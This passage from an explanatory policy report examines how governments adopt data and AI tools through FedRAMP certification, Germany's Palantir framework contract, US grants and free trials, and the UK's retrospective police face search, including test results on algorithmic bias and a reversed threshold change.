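Using demand to decide what to review first makes sense when reviewers are scarce, but it means that agency interest, the purchasing list and certification are not independent signals. Agencies' interest helped a product reach the front of the queue, being on the purchasing list was a condition of entry, and certification gave more agencies a reason to be interested. FedRAMP also promised companies extra support after authorization "to encourage adoption", so it was helping to promote the products it had vetted.

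The fast track took longer than planned. FedRAMP expected ChatGPT Enterprise to qualify at the low level by early November 2025. Nearly 100 products, including some from Anthropic, had begun the 20x process by that month, but in *AI in Action* (2025), published in December, GSA still expected the first three approvals in January. OpenAI (2026) announced approval at the moderate level in late April.

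Faster review need not be weaker. Under the older process, companies largely described their security in writing. Under 20x, FedRAMP asks for measurable results, which companies can collect automatically and keep up to date. When companies said they lacked the resources to fix dangerous weaknesses within days, FedRAMP director Pete Waterman argued that those unable to fix them quickly should not sell to federal agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026).

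### How one product got its approval

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published an investigation in March 2026 into how the older process had handled GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data. The Justice Department evaluated the product itself, approved it in early 2020 and soon deployed it. That approval put GCC High on the Marketplace as "in process" before FedRAMP's reviewers had examined it.

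The reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. After 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, they still did not have what they wanted. FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023. A former reviewer said that two assessment firms hired by Microsoft had privately told FedRAMP that they could not get the full picture either. One of them, Kratos, denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and blames the lack of a standard for such diagrams.

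Meanwhile, other agencies adopted GCC High, taking the Justice Department's approval as a sign that it met federal standards. Microsoft also sold it to defence contractors. A new FedRAMP team reopened the review in 2024, could examine only two of the many services in the package, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024. The team explained in its summary that refusal would affect agencies already using the product. FedRAMP attached conditions and a cover report that described the deficiencies and warned of unknown risks.

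This is one case, and ProPublica describes the outcome as highly unusual, but it shows how the reasoning can become circular. Agencies adopted the product partly because it appeared to have passed a review, and FedRAMP then approved it partly because agencies had adopted it. The Justice Department had its own reasons to want approval. Withdrawing a widely used product would have been costly, and the official who had authorized it could have been blamed if hackers broke in before FedRAMP endorsed her decision.

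GCC High is office software, but Dudley, who reported on it for ProPublica, sees the same pattern in the government's current enthusiasm for AI (*The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, 2026). FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, and former staff told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replied that the programme had strengthened its oversight, and that its role was "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. Agencies often lack the staff to make that decision, so FedRAMP and the agencies can end up relying on each other to judge whether a service is secure.

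### When relying on the centre is sensible

Small agencies still have good reason to defer to others' reviews. Few could test the security of a large cloud service themselves, and a company has little reason to answer detailed questions from a customer with 200 employees. FedRAMP (2025) quotes an industry group's observation that several agencies sponsor no reviews and rely entirely on work by others. Before the recent changes, final authorization could take more than a year, and FedRAMP had authorized only slightly more than 350 services in 13 years. Requiring every agency to do its own review from scratch would add to these delays and might push staff towards shadow AI, meaning tools that their organization has not approved.

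The invented figures above illustrate the same point. Suppose a small agency lacks the expertise to spot most flaws, so its own test passes 95 per cent of sound tools but also 80 per cent of unsound ones. A tool that passes this test has only a 54 per cent chance of being sound, compared with 70 per cent under the central review, so the agency does better to trust the central review.

That argument assumes that the central body has looked for the flaws and is able to refuse. FedRAMP does sometimes enforce its rules. In July 2026 it emailed the security contacts of certified services as a test, and ten services, about 1 per cent, never replied. FedRAMP placed them in remediation and began moving to revoke their certification (FedRAMP, 2026). In the case of GCC High, the central reviewers pressed questions that the Justice Department's evaluation had left open. They didn't get the answers,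 but they recorded what they didn't know in the cover report. An agency without security engineers could have read that report before deciding, provided it did not treat the certification as the decision.

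## How do framework contracts and grants spread a tool?

After a security certification, an agency must still choose a supplier and negotiate a contract. A framework contract removes most of that work. Germany's police are an unusually well-documented example because opposition parties send state ministers detailed written questions and the parliaments publish the answers.

### One tender for sixteen states

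Each of Germany's 16 states has its own police force, which keeps case files, wanted lists and messages in separate systems. In 2021 Bavaria held a Europe-wide tender for software that could search a force's systems together. It acted for Polizei 20/20 (P20), a federal and state programme to build common police IT. Only Palantir, an American data-analysis company, could offer a finished product that met the requirements, and Bavaria signed a framework contract with it on 4 March 2022. The platform, VeRA, runs on Palantir's Gotham software. Specially trained officers can use it to search tens of millions of records in seconds, including records about witnesses, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung.

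VeRA is a borderline case of AI. Baden-Württemberg, the state that later joined the contract, says the version it bought cannot use AI functions. The federal government says it cannot yet classify such software under the European Union's AI Act because the European Commission has not issued the guidelines. A contract like this would work the same way for a chatbot or a face-search tool.

When Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, announced the award, he said an independent institute would have to examine the source code, according to the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Herrmann* (2022). The police would withdraw from the contract unless the institute fully confirmed the security standards. The state parliament also had to agree before the police could use the software. The Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology, a public research body, examined the complete code and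 found no function that would let data leak out. Bavaria began regular use in December 2024, almost three years after signing.

A clause in the framework lets the federal government and every state police force order from it without a tender of their own. P20's members had agreed on this early, Bavaria's interior ministry explained in the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 09.12. bis 11.12.2025* (2025). Each government decides whether and when to join. The federal interior ministry alone can trigger a "Bundes-VeRA", a single order for all P20 members. When a Social Democratic member asked whether Bavaria would get a discount or refund if others signed up, the Bavarian ministry replied that the state would gain nothing. Herrmann still campaigned for other governments to join, saying in the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Herrmann* (2025) that he wanted police to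 use VeRA nationwide and that Europe had no competitive alternative.

### Signing a day before the price rose

Baden-Württemberg, Bavaria's western neighbour, decided in a September 2024 security package to acquire such a platform. In October its interior ministry told the police technology office to use the Bavarian contract. The office met Bavarian colleagues in November, visited police in Hesse, which already used Palantir, and signed on 20 March 2025.

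The date mattered because the framework's price list set a significant increase for states that joined after 21 March, three years after the award. The ministry gave this account in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Verwendung der Palantir-Software in der Landesverwaltung Baden-Württemberg* (2025), a reply to Social Democratic members of the state parliament. The price would have doubled, according to a Tagesschau report cited in heise online's *Baden-Württemberg decides on the use of Palantir*.

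The state agreed to pay about €25 million over five years and expected to spend a further €2 million on hardware, data lines and other contractors. It pays for the licence quarterly in advance. The ministry compared the right to use the software to a "Flatrate", an all-you-can-use tariff, and said the state had no duty to use it. The contract ends after five years even if the police start using the software late. The framework had already fixed the contract's length, termination options and commercial conditions, so the two sides negotiated only a standard IT contract and a data processing agreement. The news agency dpa reported that the contract has no exit clause.

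Under a flat rate, each extra search costs the police only staff time, so they have a reason to spread the large fixed fee over more searches. Bavaria ran almost 100 analyses between September 2024 and mid-May 2025, some of them for property crimes, as heise online's *German investigators also use big data for minor crimes* reported. At that pace, about 140 a year, Baden-Württemberg would pay some €35,000 per analysis, and running twice as many would halve that figure at almost no extra cost. Nothing in the ministry's answers shows that it thinks this way, and the law limits when police can search, but anyone reviewing the contract for value would notice that more searches lower the cost of each one.

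### Which approval steps remained

| Step | What happened in Baden-Württemberg |
|---|---|
| Deciding that the police need a platform | The state government decided in September 2024 |
| Comparing suppliers | The state relied on Bavaria's tender of 2021 |
| Negotiating price, length and exit | The framework had fixed them |
| Testing security | The state relied on the audit done for Bavaria |
| Voting the money | Parliament did so in the December 2024 budget |
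| Releasing the purchase | The interior ministry did so on 18 February 2025 |
| Reading the contract | The ministry refused to show it to parliament |
| Passing a law that allows use | Parliament did so in November 2025, eight months after the signing |
| Approving each analysis | Under the bill, the head of a police authority must give a written order with reasons |

The framework removed the competition and most of the bargaining. It left the political decisions in place, but parliament took the most important one late. The ministry sent the parliamentary groups a bill allowing automated data analysis on 30 July 2025, more than four months after the police had signed the contract. First reading and a public hearing followed in October. According to a petition report of the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, officials had begun drafting the law before the signing. But by the vote in November,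 rejecting the bill would have meant paying for software that the police could not lawfully use.

The price deadline explains much of this order, and simple arithmetic shows how. Suppose the price would have doubled from €25 million to €50 million and the state could not leave the contract. Signing early costs €25 million whether or not the law passes. Waiting costs €50 million if it passes and nothing if it fails. A ministry that puts the chance of the law passing at p should therefore sign early if

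50p > 25

that is, if it thinks the law is more likely than not. The governing parties held a majority, so signing was a reasonable bet for the ministry. The calculation treats p as fixed, however, and signing probably raised it, because the money was then committed. Palantir and Bavaria had agreed the deadline three years earlier, without knowing when Baden-Württemberg's parliament would be ready to vote.

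Members of parliament had to decide without seeing the contract. The ministry argued that publishing it would show criminals how the police work, expose Palantir's trade secrets and make the state liable to the company. It rejected a redacted version because almost nothing would remain, and a classified version because even a slight risk of a leak was too great. It said the number of users could help an expert reconstruct the system's design and pricing. Some of this is plausible for technical specifications, but it is less convincing for termination rights, which reveal nothing about how detectives work and which members needed to know to judge the consequences of voting no. The ministry also said it could not compare terms with Palantir's contracts in Bavaria, Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia because it did not know them.

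In *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht*, an article on Palantir and ministerial accountability, Nicklas (2026) argues that a government can answer to parliament only if there is enough knowledge of the software its departments use. Otherwise, he warns, political responsibility risks becoming empty.

Some controls apply after the purchase. The bill listed the data the police may combine and excluded intelligence service files, material from bugged homes and any direct connection to the internet. It provided for logs and spot checks of who had searched for what, and the ministry said a parliamentary control committee would review the system four times a year. Each analysis needs a written order, which resembles a warrant but is signed by a senior police officer instead of a judge. These rules restrain individual searches more than a tender would have, but only if the police follow them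 and somebody checks. The state's data protection commissioner, Tobias Keber, took part in drafting the bill but thought it did not fully meet the standards the Federal Constitutional Court had set in 2023. His office had not yet examined the software when the vote came.

### The ministry's reasons

The ministry mainly argued that no alternative was ready to use. It told the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, in *Palantir Gotham* (2025), that only Palantir had met the requirements of Bavaria's tender, and that it had no reliable information about other suppliers beyond their names. Judging them would have required a new Europe-wide tender, followed by development and testing, a delay the ministry considered unacceptable after recent attacks. It also doubted whether the state was allowed to hold a tender, because the state had registered its own need when Bavaria held one for P20.

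That doubt shows how a framework can discourage a later search. A state that joins a common tender may be legally tied to the result before it orders anything. By 2025, the finding that nobody else could do the job was three years old.

Rival companies disagreed that Palantir was the only option. heise online's *Palantir under pressure* reports that a firm from Metzingen in Baden-Württemberg said it could install its own product in a state police force within a few months, though it had an obvious interest in saying so and no pilot project to support the claim. Kai Martius of the security company Secunet described a circle in which German firms do not invest because politicians make no commitments, and politicians then buy American software because German firms have nothing ready. Secunet's consortium had shown that a national platform was feasible but dropped the project for lack of start-up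 money. If Martius is right, a framework contract with a single supplier contributes to the lack of alternatives that later buyers give as their reason for using it.

The ministry's second argument was that operating the system in its own data centres gives it control and prevents "structural dependencies". The software runs on police-owned servers in the Hessian state's data centre in Wiesbaden, with no connection to the public internet. Palantir's staff cannot enter unsupervised or move data in or out. Yet two weeks earlier, the ministry had told parliament that the software is too complex to run without Palantir's support. Keeping the servers in Germany addresses the fear that American authorities could obtain the data, but the police still depend on one company for repairs, updates and changes.

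The ministry called the purchase an interim solution. In July 2025 the cabinet decided to exclude Palantir's AI products and not to use the contract's options for up to four one-year extensions. Thomas Strobl, then interior minister, had also started a project with Airbus and Schwarz Digits, the IT arm of a retail group, to develop a European replacement.

### What happened in 2026

The police expected to start using the software in the second quarter of 2026. In July the ministry told the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, in *Einführung der Palantir-Software in der Landesverwaltung Baden-Württemberg* (2026), that it was still not in operational use. The data line to Wiesbaden was in place, but the ministry blamed the delay on encryption, connections and coordination among the partners. As of 3 December, the system was due to be ready before the end of the year, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's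 *Warum Baden-Württemberg zunächst weiter an Palantir festhält*.

Joining the contract had taken about six months, and making the tool work has taken another 20. A framework does not remove the technical work of adopting a tool. London's police had the same experience after buying face search through a framework. If Baden-Württemberg starts using the tool at the end of 2026 and the full €25 million falls due, it will pay nearly €8 million a year for a little over three years of use, instead of the planned €5 million a year.

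The delay gave opponents time to organize. The Greens, who governed with the Christian Democrats (CDU), had voted for the law in parliament. In November 2025 the two parties also asked the government to work towards a European product, while the Social Democrats wanted the state to give up Palantir's software altogether (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2025). The Green candidate, Cem Özdemir, then campaigned in the state election on replacing Palantir as quickly as possible. He became minister-president, again in coalition with the CDU, and their agreement promised a European alternative by 2030 at the latest, the year the contract ends.

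In July 2026 the Social Democrats moved for an immediate exit and lost (Stuttgarter Zeitung, *„Palantir-Entscheidung war und ist ein Fehler“*). Later that month, 91.7 per cent of voters in a ballot of Green party members wanted a stop as soon as possible (Stuttgarter Zeitung, *Urabstimmung*). Turnout was just under 40 per cent. The government has kept the contract. It has signed nothing with Airbus or Schwarz Digits because it now prefers to wait for a set of analysis modules that P20 decided early in 2026 to build.

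The federal government has not ordered the software under the framework contract. In May 2023 it left a plan for a shared interim platform, preferring to build its own. On 21 March 2025, the day of the price deadline, the Bundesrat, which represents the states, asked it to return to that plan, according to heise online's *Federal Council calls for rapid deployment for the police*. Police 20/20's own data store was not expected before 2030. Alexander Dobrindt, who became federal interior minister that May, has said he has no reservations about software just because Palantir makes it, and Joswig (2026), in *Dobrindt hält Thiel die Tür auf*, reported that security experts' advice against the company did not trouble him. However, his ministry told parliament that it had still not chosen a product for the federal police bodies and would follow the modular approach, according to heise online's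 *Phantom Palantir*. Bills that would allow these bodies to use automated analysis were under discussion in August, according to Rohrbach (2026) in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*. She objects that the bills do not address the danger of police searching everybody's data to find one suspect.

At least seven states have spoken out against Palantir, including Lower Saxony, Hamburg, Schleswig-Holstein and Rhineland-Palatinate. Lower Saxony's interior minister, Daniela Behrens, called the software "unmanageable". Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia had bought it separately before Bavaria's tender. In more than four years, the clause has brought in one of the other 15 states, which joined in the last two days before the price went up. The low entry cost and completed tender sped up a government that already wanted the software, but did not persuade governments that objected to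 the supplier.

North Rhine-Westphalia then held its own tender. *One of four German states ends Palantir contract* (Monroy, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the state chose Celonis, a Munich company, for up to seven years. The state will have paid Palantir €39 million by the time their contract ends in October 2027, and its interior ministry says Celonis is cheaper. The result weakens the claim that the market offers no alternative, at least by late 2026. It does not prove that a replacement was ready in March 2025, and Celonis has yet to run the state's searches.

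The practice survived the change of supplier. Herbert Reul, the state's interior minister, said he had always made clear that he would not take the technology away from investigators. Tom Jennissen of Digital Society, a civil rights group, told a newspaper that this was the real problem, because automated data processing now shapes police work whichever company provides it. Similarly, Baden-Württemberg's promised European successor would end the state's dependence on Palantir, but police would still routinely search all their records together.

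Bavaria itself remains with Palantir. Its contract runs out in April 2027, and in September its ministry said that a one-year extension appeared necessary until a German or European product was available. Hesse's licence is also due to expire in 2027, according to ntv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026). Bäuerle (2026) reports in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* that constitutional complaints are already pending against two of the new state laws on automated analysis.

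### Federal money and American city councils

American police departments usually belong to a city or county whose elected council votes on their budget. A federal grant weakens that control because the council does not have to provide the money. In *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement*, Crump (2016) traced how this happened in three West Coast cities.

Seattle's police bought two small drones with more than $80,000 from a federal homeland security grant. Council members learned of them in 2012, after a civil liberties group obtained records from the federal aviation regulator. The mayor cancelled the programme in February 2013 after public protests.

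In Oakland, the Domain Awareness Center began as a security project for the port, paid for by federal port security grants. Officials then planned to extend it across the city and add street cameras, licence-plate readers and gunfire sensors. The council accepted the money in stages. As the plans became better known, residents packed the meetings, and in March 2014 the council limited the centre to the port.

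A regional agency that runs shared information systems for many police forces used federal money to supply officers around San Diego with mobile devices. Officers could use them to photograph a person in the street and compare the face with booking photographs. The agency answered to an association of local governments, so no city council had to debate face recognition before officers used it. The public learned about the devices from journalists in 2013.

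Crump called this surveillance policymaking by procurement. A council that approves a grant is deciding whether to accept money, and the rules for using the equipment come later, if at all. She proposed giving elected local bodies a real decision before police acquire such tools. She chose cities where the purchases became controversial, so her cases show how a tool can avoid scrutiny but not how often this happens. In Seattle and Oakland, councils and mayors could still reverse course. Neither city had a five-year contract to pay off, so stopping was much cheaper than it would be in Baden-Württemberg.

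The terms of a grant affect what police buy. The Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance Grant, a large US federal programme for local policing, forbids recipients to use the money in place of their own spending, which directs it towards things the police do not yet have. The law requires a city to put its application before its governing body at least 30 days before submitting it, which lets the council read the proposal but not veto it. In Germany, parliament voted the money first and saw the rules for its use later, but in both countries elected members approved a sum before they had settled what it was for.

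Grants also end, and the city then has to meet the fees for storage, software and repairs itself or bear the switching costs.

### Joining contracts and trying for free

Cooperative purchasing lets American police departments buy through another public body's contract, as the Bavarian clause does for German forces. Sourcewell, a public agency in Minnesota, runs tenders for whole categories of goods and lets governments across the country buy from the winners. NASPO ValuePoint does the same for state officials. Federal grant rules encourage such agreements, so a police department can use a federal grant to buy from a Sourcewell supplier, and its council may see neither a competition nor a local cost.

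Unlike Bavaria's framework, these schemes commonly award contracts to several companies in a category, which gives buyers a choice of product and limits the power of any one supplier. A council can also insist on a local competition. The schemes offer a saving to small towns that could not run a proper tender for body cameras, and joint buyers may get a better price.

Companies that sell to police, including the camera makers Axon and Flock Safety, also advertise help with finding grants and preparing applications. Without that help, a small department that has no grant writer may get no grant. But the company then helps describe the problem its product will solve, which the buyer would do in an ordinary purchase.

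Free trials let agencies start using a tool without buying it. In April 2017 Taser renamed itself Axon and offered every police officer in the United States a free body camera for a year, with storage and training included. Departments still had to accept the offer, and those that did had to decide at the end of the year whether to pay, with their video already stored in Axon's system.

Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs collected from the internet, gave trial accounts to individual police officers. Officers needed no budget, tender or signature to use them, so they bypassed the usual approval steps. BuzzFeed News reported in 2021 that people at 1,803 publicly funded bodies, most of them police departments, had used or tried the tool. Some police chiefs said they had not known their officers were using it. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit brought by the American Civil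 Liberties Union and agreed to stop giving officers trial accounts without their employers' knowledge or approval.

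## What happened when face search was built into Britain's national police database?

The Home Office built face search into the Police National Database, which British police officers already used, so they could search for faces without a tender or a trial account. The database opened in 2011. According to the Home Office, it grew out of the Bichard Inquiry, which followed the murder of two schoolgirls in Soham in 2002 and recommended a single national view of the intelligence that local forces held. Liberty Investigates reported that the database's 19 million custody photographs include many people who were never charged.

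### How a search works

An officer starts with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person. Software finds the face, measures its features and turns them into a template, a list of numbers that represents the face. It then compares this template with the template of each custody photograph and gives every pair a similarity score. The officer gets a ranked list of candidates.

Two settings determine the length of the list, as explained in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the police algorithm by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. One caps the number of candidates, and the other, the match threshold, is the lowest score that puts a photograph on the list.

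The score measures how closely two faces resemble each other, not whether they belong to the same person. Suppose a search finds three photographs that score 0.91, 0.83 and 0.76. With a threshold of 0.75 the officer sees all three, and with 0.8 the officer sees the top two. If the right man scored only 0.83 because the shop camera caught him at a bad angle, then with a threshold of 0.9 the officer sees only a stranger.

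A candidate who only looks like the person in the probe is a false positive. Raising the threshold removes false positives because strangers usually score lower than the right person. It also removes leads, because some of the right people score low too, especially in poor pictures. If the person in the probe has never been in custody, every candidate is a false positive, and someone whose photograph police kept may become a suspect in a case they have nothing to do with.

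### A quarter of a million searches a year

Police made little use of face search at first. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that London's Metropolitan Police ran about 30,000 face searches in 2024, more than ten times its 2019 total. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the Home Office replaced the algorithm in 2021, and that its tests the following year found the new one returned seven times as many correct matches. Liberty Investigates found that searches of the national database rose by 330 per cent in one year. Parliament's science office, POST, put the number of retrospective searches in 2024 at 252,798, above the target of 200,000 that the policing minister set in 2023. Forces ran 291,341 in the year to March 2026.

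Officers already had access in 2019, so access alone doesn't explain this growth. After that, the search worked better, ministers pushed for it, and police had more footage from phones and doorbells to search with.

Police introduced the search to catch serious and violent offenders, but by 2024 they were also using it to investigate mail theft and anti-social behaviour. This looks like function creep, where a system is gradually used for purposes beyond those it was approved for, although the minister had openly asked for searches across all types of crime.

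In 2025 His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) urged police forces to "fully exploit" the technology. It recommended requiring officers to check any images against the national database before closing an investigation. Chief constables do not have to follow the inspectorate's recommendations, but a detective in a force that adopted this one would need a reason not to search. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, welcomed the recommendation, although its members had known for months that the algorithm was biased.

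### What the laboratory measured

The algorithm was version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, released in 2020. Cognitec had updated the software several times by the end of 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, but the police database still ran the old version. Police forces could not install a newer version themselves because the Home Office ran the database.

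The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm with pictures of 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. In 3,513 searches, the volunteer's photograph was in the collection, so the laboratory could count how often the algorithm found it. Another 3,914 searches were for volunteers whose photographs were not in the collection, so any candidate above the threshold was a false positive.

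With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The table shows the results after the laboratory applied a threshold. The second column covers people who were in the collection, and the others cover people who were not.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positive, everyone | White people | Asian people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
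| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 3.8 per cent for women and 1.5 per cent for men. It was 5.2 per cent for people in their twenties and 0.1 per cent for those aged 42 and over. The rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women, which was 0.1 per cent. That ratio is unstable, because the test included only 82 white women, so 0.1 per cent can hardly represent more than one or two false matches. The ratio falls to 12 at a threshold of 0.75 and to about 5 at 0.7. The direction of the bias is still clear, because Black women had the higher rate at all three thresholds and the gap in percentage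 points grows as the threshold falls.

A high threshold also produces unequal results. At 0.9 the algorithm made no false matches, but it found 98 per cent of the Asian volunteers, 91 per cent of the white ones and 87 per cent of the Black ones.

The test was easier than police searches are, because the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and the collection was about a hundredth the size of the police database. Each additional photograph is another chance for a false match. If those chances were independent, a false positive rate of 0.2 per cent among 180,000 photographs would become about 19 per cent among 19 million. The real increase is probably smaller, since some faces repeatedly produce false matches while others produce none, but the laboratory's rates should not be read as the rates in police use.

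The laboratory also estimated who would wrongly top the list at a threshold of 0.7 if police searched for people in the same proportions as they arrest them. Black women would be 1 per cent of the people searched for but 9 per cent of the false top candidates, while white men would be 69 per cent and 29 per cent. Even so, the laboratory concluded that the choice of whom to search for can affect the balance of candidates more than the algorithm's bias does, an effect that a fairer algorithm would not correct.

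The Home Office told the public in December 2025 that at the threshold police used, the search found the right person more than 99 per cent of the time. In the laboratory's results, the rate reaches 99 per cent only at thresholds of 0.8 and below, so police were probably using a threshold at which the bias was large.

### One month at a higher threshold

Wilding and Boffey reported, drawing on NPCC documents, that police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The NPCC then ordered the threshold raised to a level that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56 per cent to 14 per cent.

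Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to the documents, the change reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness", and a once effective tactic now gave results "of limited benefit". The NPCC reversed its decision the next month. The Home Office and the NPCC later refused to say which threshold was in use.

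Both changes were fast because the system was supplied centrally. One order reduced the bias for every force in the country, which would have taken dozens of separate decisions if each force had bought its own system, and a second order brought the bias back just as quickly.

It is hard to say how much the police lost that month, because a "possible match" may be the right person or a stranger. Out of every 100 searches, 56 returned a candidate at the old threshold and 14 did at the higher one. If the higher threshold worked as well on police images as the strictest setting did in the laboratory, with no false positives and about 92 per cent of the right people found, then the right person was in the database in only about 15 of those 100 searches. In that case, at least 41 of the 56 searches would have returned only strangers, and the police would have lost about one true lead to the safeguard.

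Blurred camera stills could make that estimate badly wrong. A poor image lowers the right person's score, so the higher threshold may have hidden many more real suspects than it would have in the laboratory. At most, if all 56 searches had found the right person, the change lost 42 true leads. The actual loss must lie between the estimate and this maximum, and the police could have narrowed the range by following up a sample of the candidates that the higher threshold removed. Neither the figures that Wilding and Boffey published nor the Home Office's account of the tests includes such a check.

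In Scotland, true leads appear to be much rarer than possible matches. A review involving the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found evidence of a positive match or lead in 81 of 4,006 face searches, or 2 per cent. The total includes searches of a separate database of child abuse images, and police may not have recorded every success, so the rate is a rough guide at best.

The forces treated the old rate, at which 56 per cent of searches produced a candidate, as the baseline. They therefore counted the drop to 14 per cent under the safeguard as a loss of 42 percentage points, whether the lost candidates were useful leads or false matches. Had the Home Office launched the search with the higher threshold, 14 per cent would have been the normal rate. Anyone who wanted 56 per cent would then have had to propose a lower threshold and defend the extra false positives, many of them among Black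 women. Instead, the people who wanted fewer errors had to defend the lost leads. Experiments on default settings have found that people are similarly reluctant to give up an option they feel they already have.

Officers also see only one side of the tradeoff, when a search that used to return names returns none. A woman whose photograph is no longer shown to detectives never learns that it once was, so she cannot tell the NPCC that the new threshold benefits her.

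The forces still had a serious argument, because some of the missing candidates were probably real offenders, and their victims had an interest in the result too. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, thought the episode raised the question of whether the tool is useful only if its users accept the bias. That goes a little too far, since 14 per cent of searches still returned candidates. The laboratory noted that the threshold might need tuning to the type of case, so police could have kept a low one for murders, where a team has the staff to rule out 20 strangers, and a high one for stolen parcels, where an officer has no such help.

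### The human check

The Home Office's main defence is that people, rather than the algorithm, make the decisions. Search results count as intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator looks at every candidate, an investigating officer looks again, and both must seek other evidence before anyone acts. After the tests, police reissued the training and guidance on these checks. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database.

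These checks catch many errors, but the laboratory did not test them, so nobody knows how many. Operators who would never confuse two people chosen at random may well confuse the faces they are checking, because the software has already picked out those that look most like the probe. The clean record on arrests soon ended. POST reports that retrospective face search was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. There is no count of people whom officers questioned and then let go.

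HMICFRS inspected the searches in 2026 at the Home Office's request. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face comparison software, lists the inspection's findings. Officers sometimes relied too heavily on a possible match without making enough other checks. Police did not always log their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. Forces also kept custody photographs they should have deleted, so searches included people who should not have been in them.

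The inspectorate also found that 74 per cent of searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. That is higher than the 56 per cent that forces had pushed to restore, though the two figures may not cover the same databases. The 74 per cent figure is not evidence that police had gone back to the stricter setting.

### Who knew

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, could have questioned the reversal if it had known about it. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said on 5 December that the ICO had learned of the bias only the week before. Police chiefs had known for about 14 months. Keaney called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO "despite regular engagement with the Home Office and police bodies", and asked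 the Home Office for an urgent explanation. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the ICO was still pressing forces in August 2026 to improve how they handle data in facial recognition.

Elected police and crime commissioners, who hold local forces to account, were no better informed. Four of their national leads wrote in a joint statement that the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design" (APCC, 2025). The post of national biometrics commissioner was vacant for almost a year before William Webster took it up in November 2025.

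The silence mattered because the 2024 decision was a trade-off between leads and errors, and only people who wanted leads took part. A regulator might have accepted the lower threshold, but it would probably have asked how many of the lost matches were real.

### The replacement and the planned law

The Home Office's longer-term answer is a different algorithm, from the French company Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the laboratory tested it in a similar way and found a range of thresholds at which it identified every listed person and returned no false positives for any group. If that holds on real police images, forces will no longer have to choose between leads and fairness, and the argument of 2024 will end. But good photographs may have made this algorithm look more accurate than it is, as they did with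 the last one. Someone will also still have to choose its threshold, and officers who are used to getting a candidate in most searches may complain again if they get fewer.

In December 2025 the Home Office planned to try the new algorithm in operational use early in 2026. By November 2026 it expected forces to be able to adopt it "from next year", according to its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). At about 24,000 searches a month, police will have run more than half a million searches between the reversal and the new system's arrival. Liberty, a campaign group, had called for an immediate halt to the rollout of facial recognition until safeguards were in place (Liberty (2025)), and Big Brother Watch said that a government serious about consulting the public would stop using it in the meantime, but ministers neither halted the rollout nor suspended its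 use.

The replacement will be part of a new national facial matching service that could do more than the old search. Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* cites a Home Office report on the service's ability to support street checks, in which officers photograph a person and check the face on a phone. The Home Office said it had no plans to introduce these checks nationally, but its officials had discussed the possibility with police forces several times.

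The public consultation ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. The consultation paper argued that existing law did not give police the confidence to use facial recognition "at a significantly greater scale". It also asked whether police should be able to search passport and driving licence photographs directly rather than through the Home Office, as they must now. The passport database covers more than 45 million people. Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner, objected that people handed over these pictures to drive or travel, not to help with criminal investigations.

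In its response of 4 November 2026, the government promised independent tests for bias, a legal code of practice for police, and a watchdog that could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology. The testing rule bears most directly on the events of 2024, when police had a bad test result and went back to the old setting anyway. Its value will depend on whether police must act on a bad result or only commission the test. The government also promised that police may use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people could be present in an area. That makes sense for live cameras in a street but puts no obvious limit on searches of a database.

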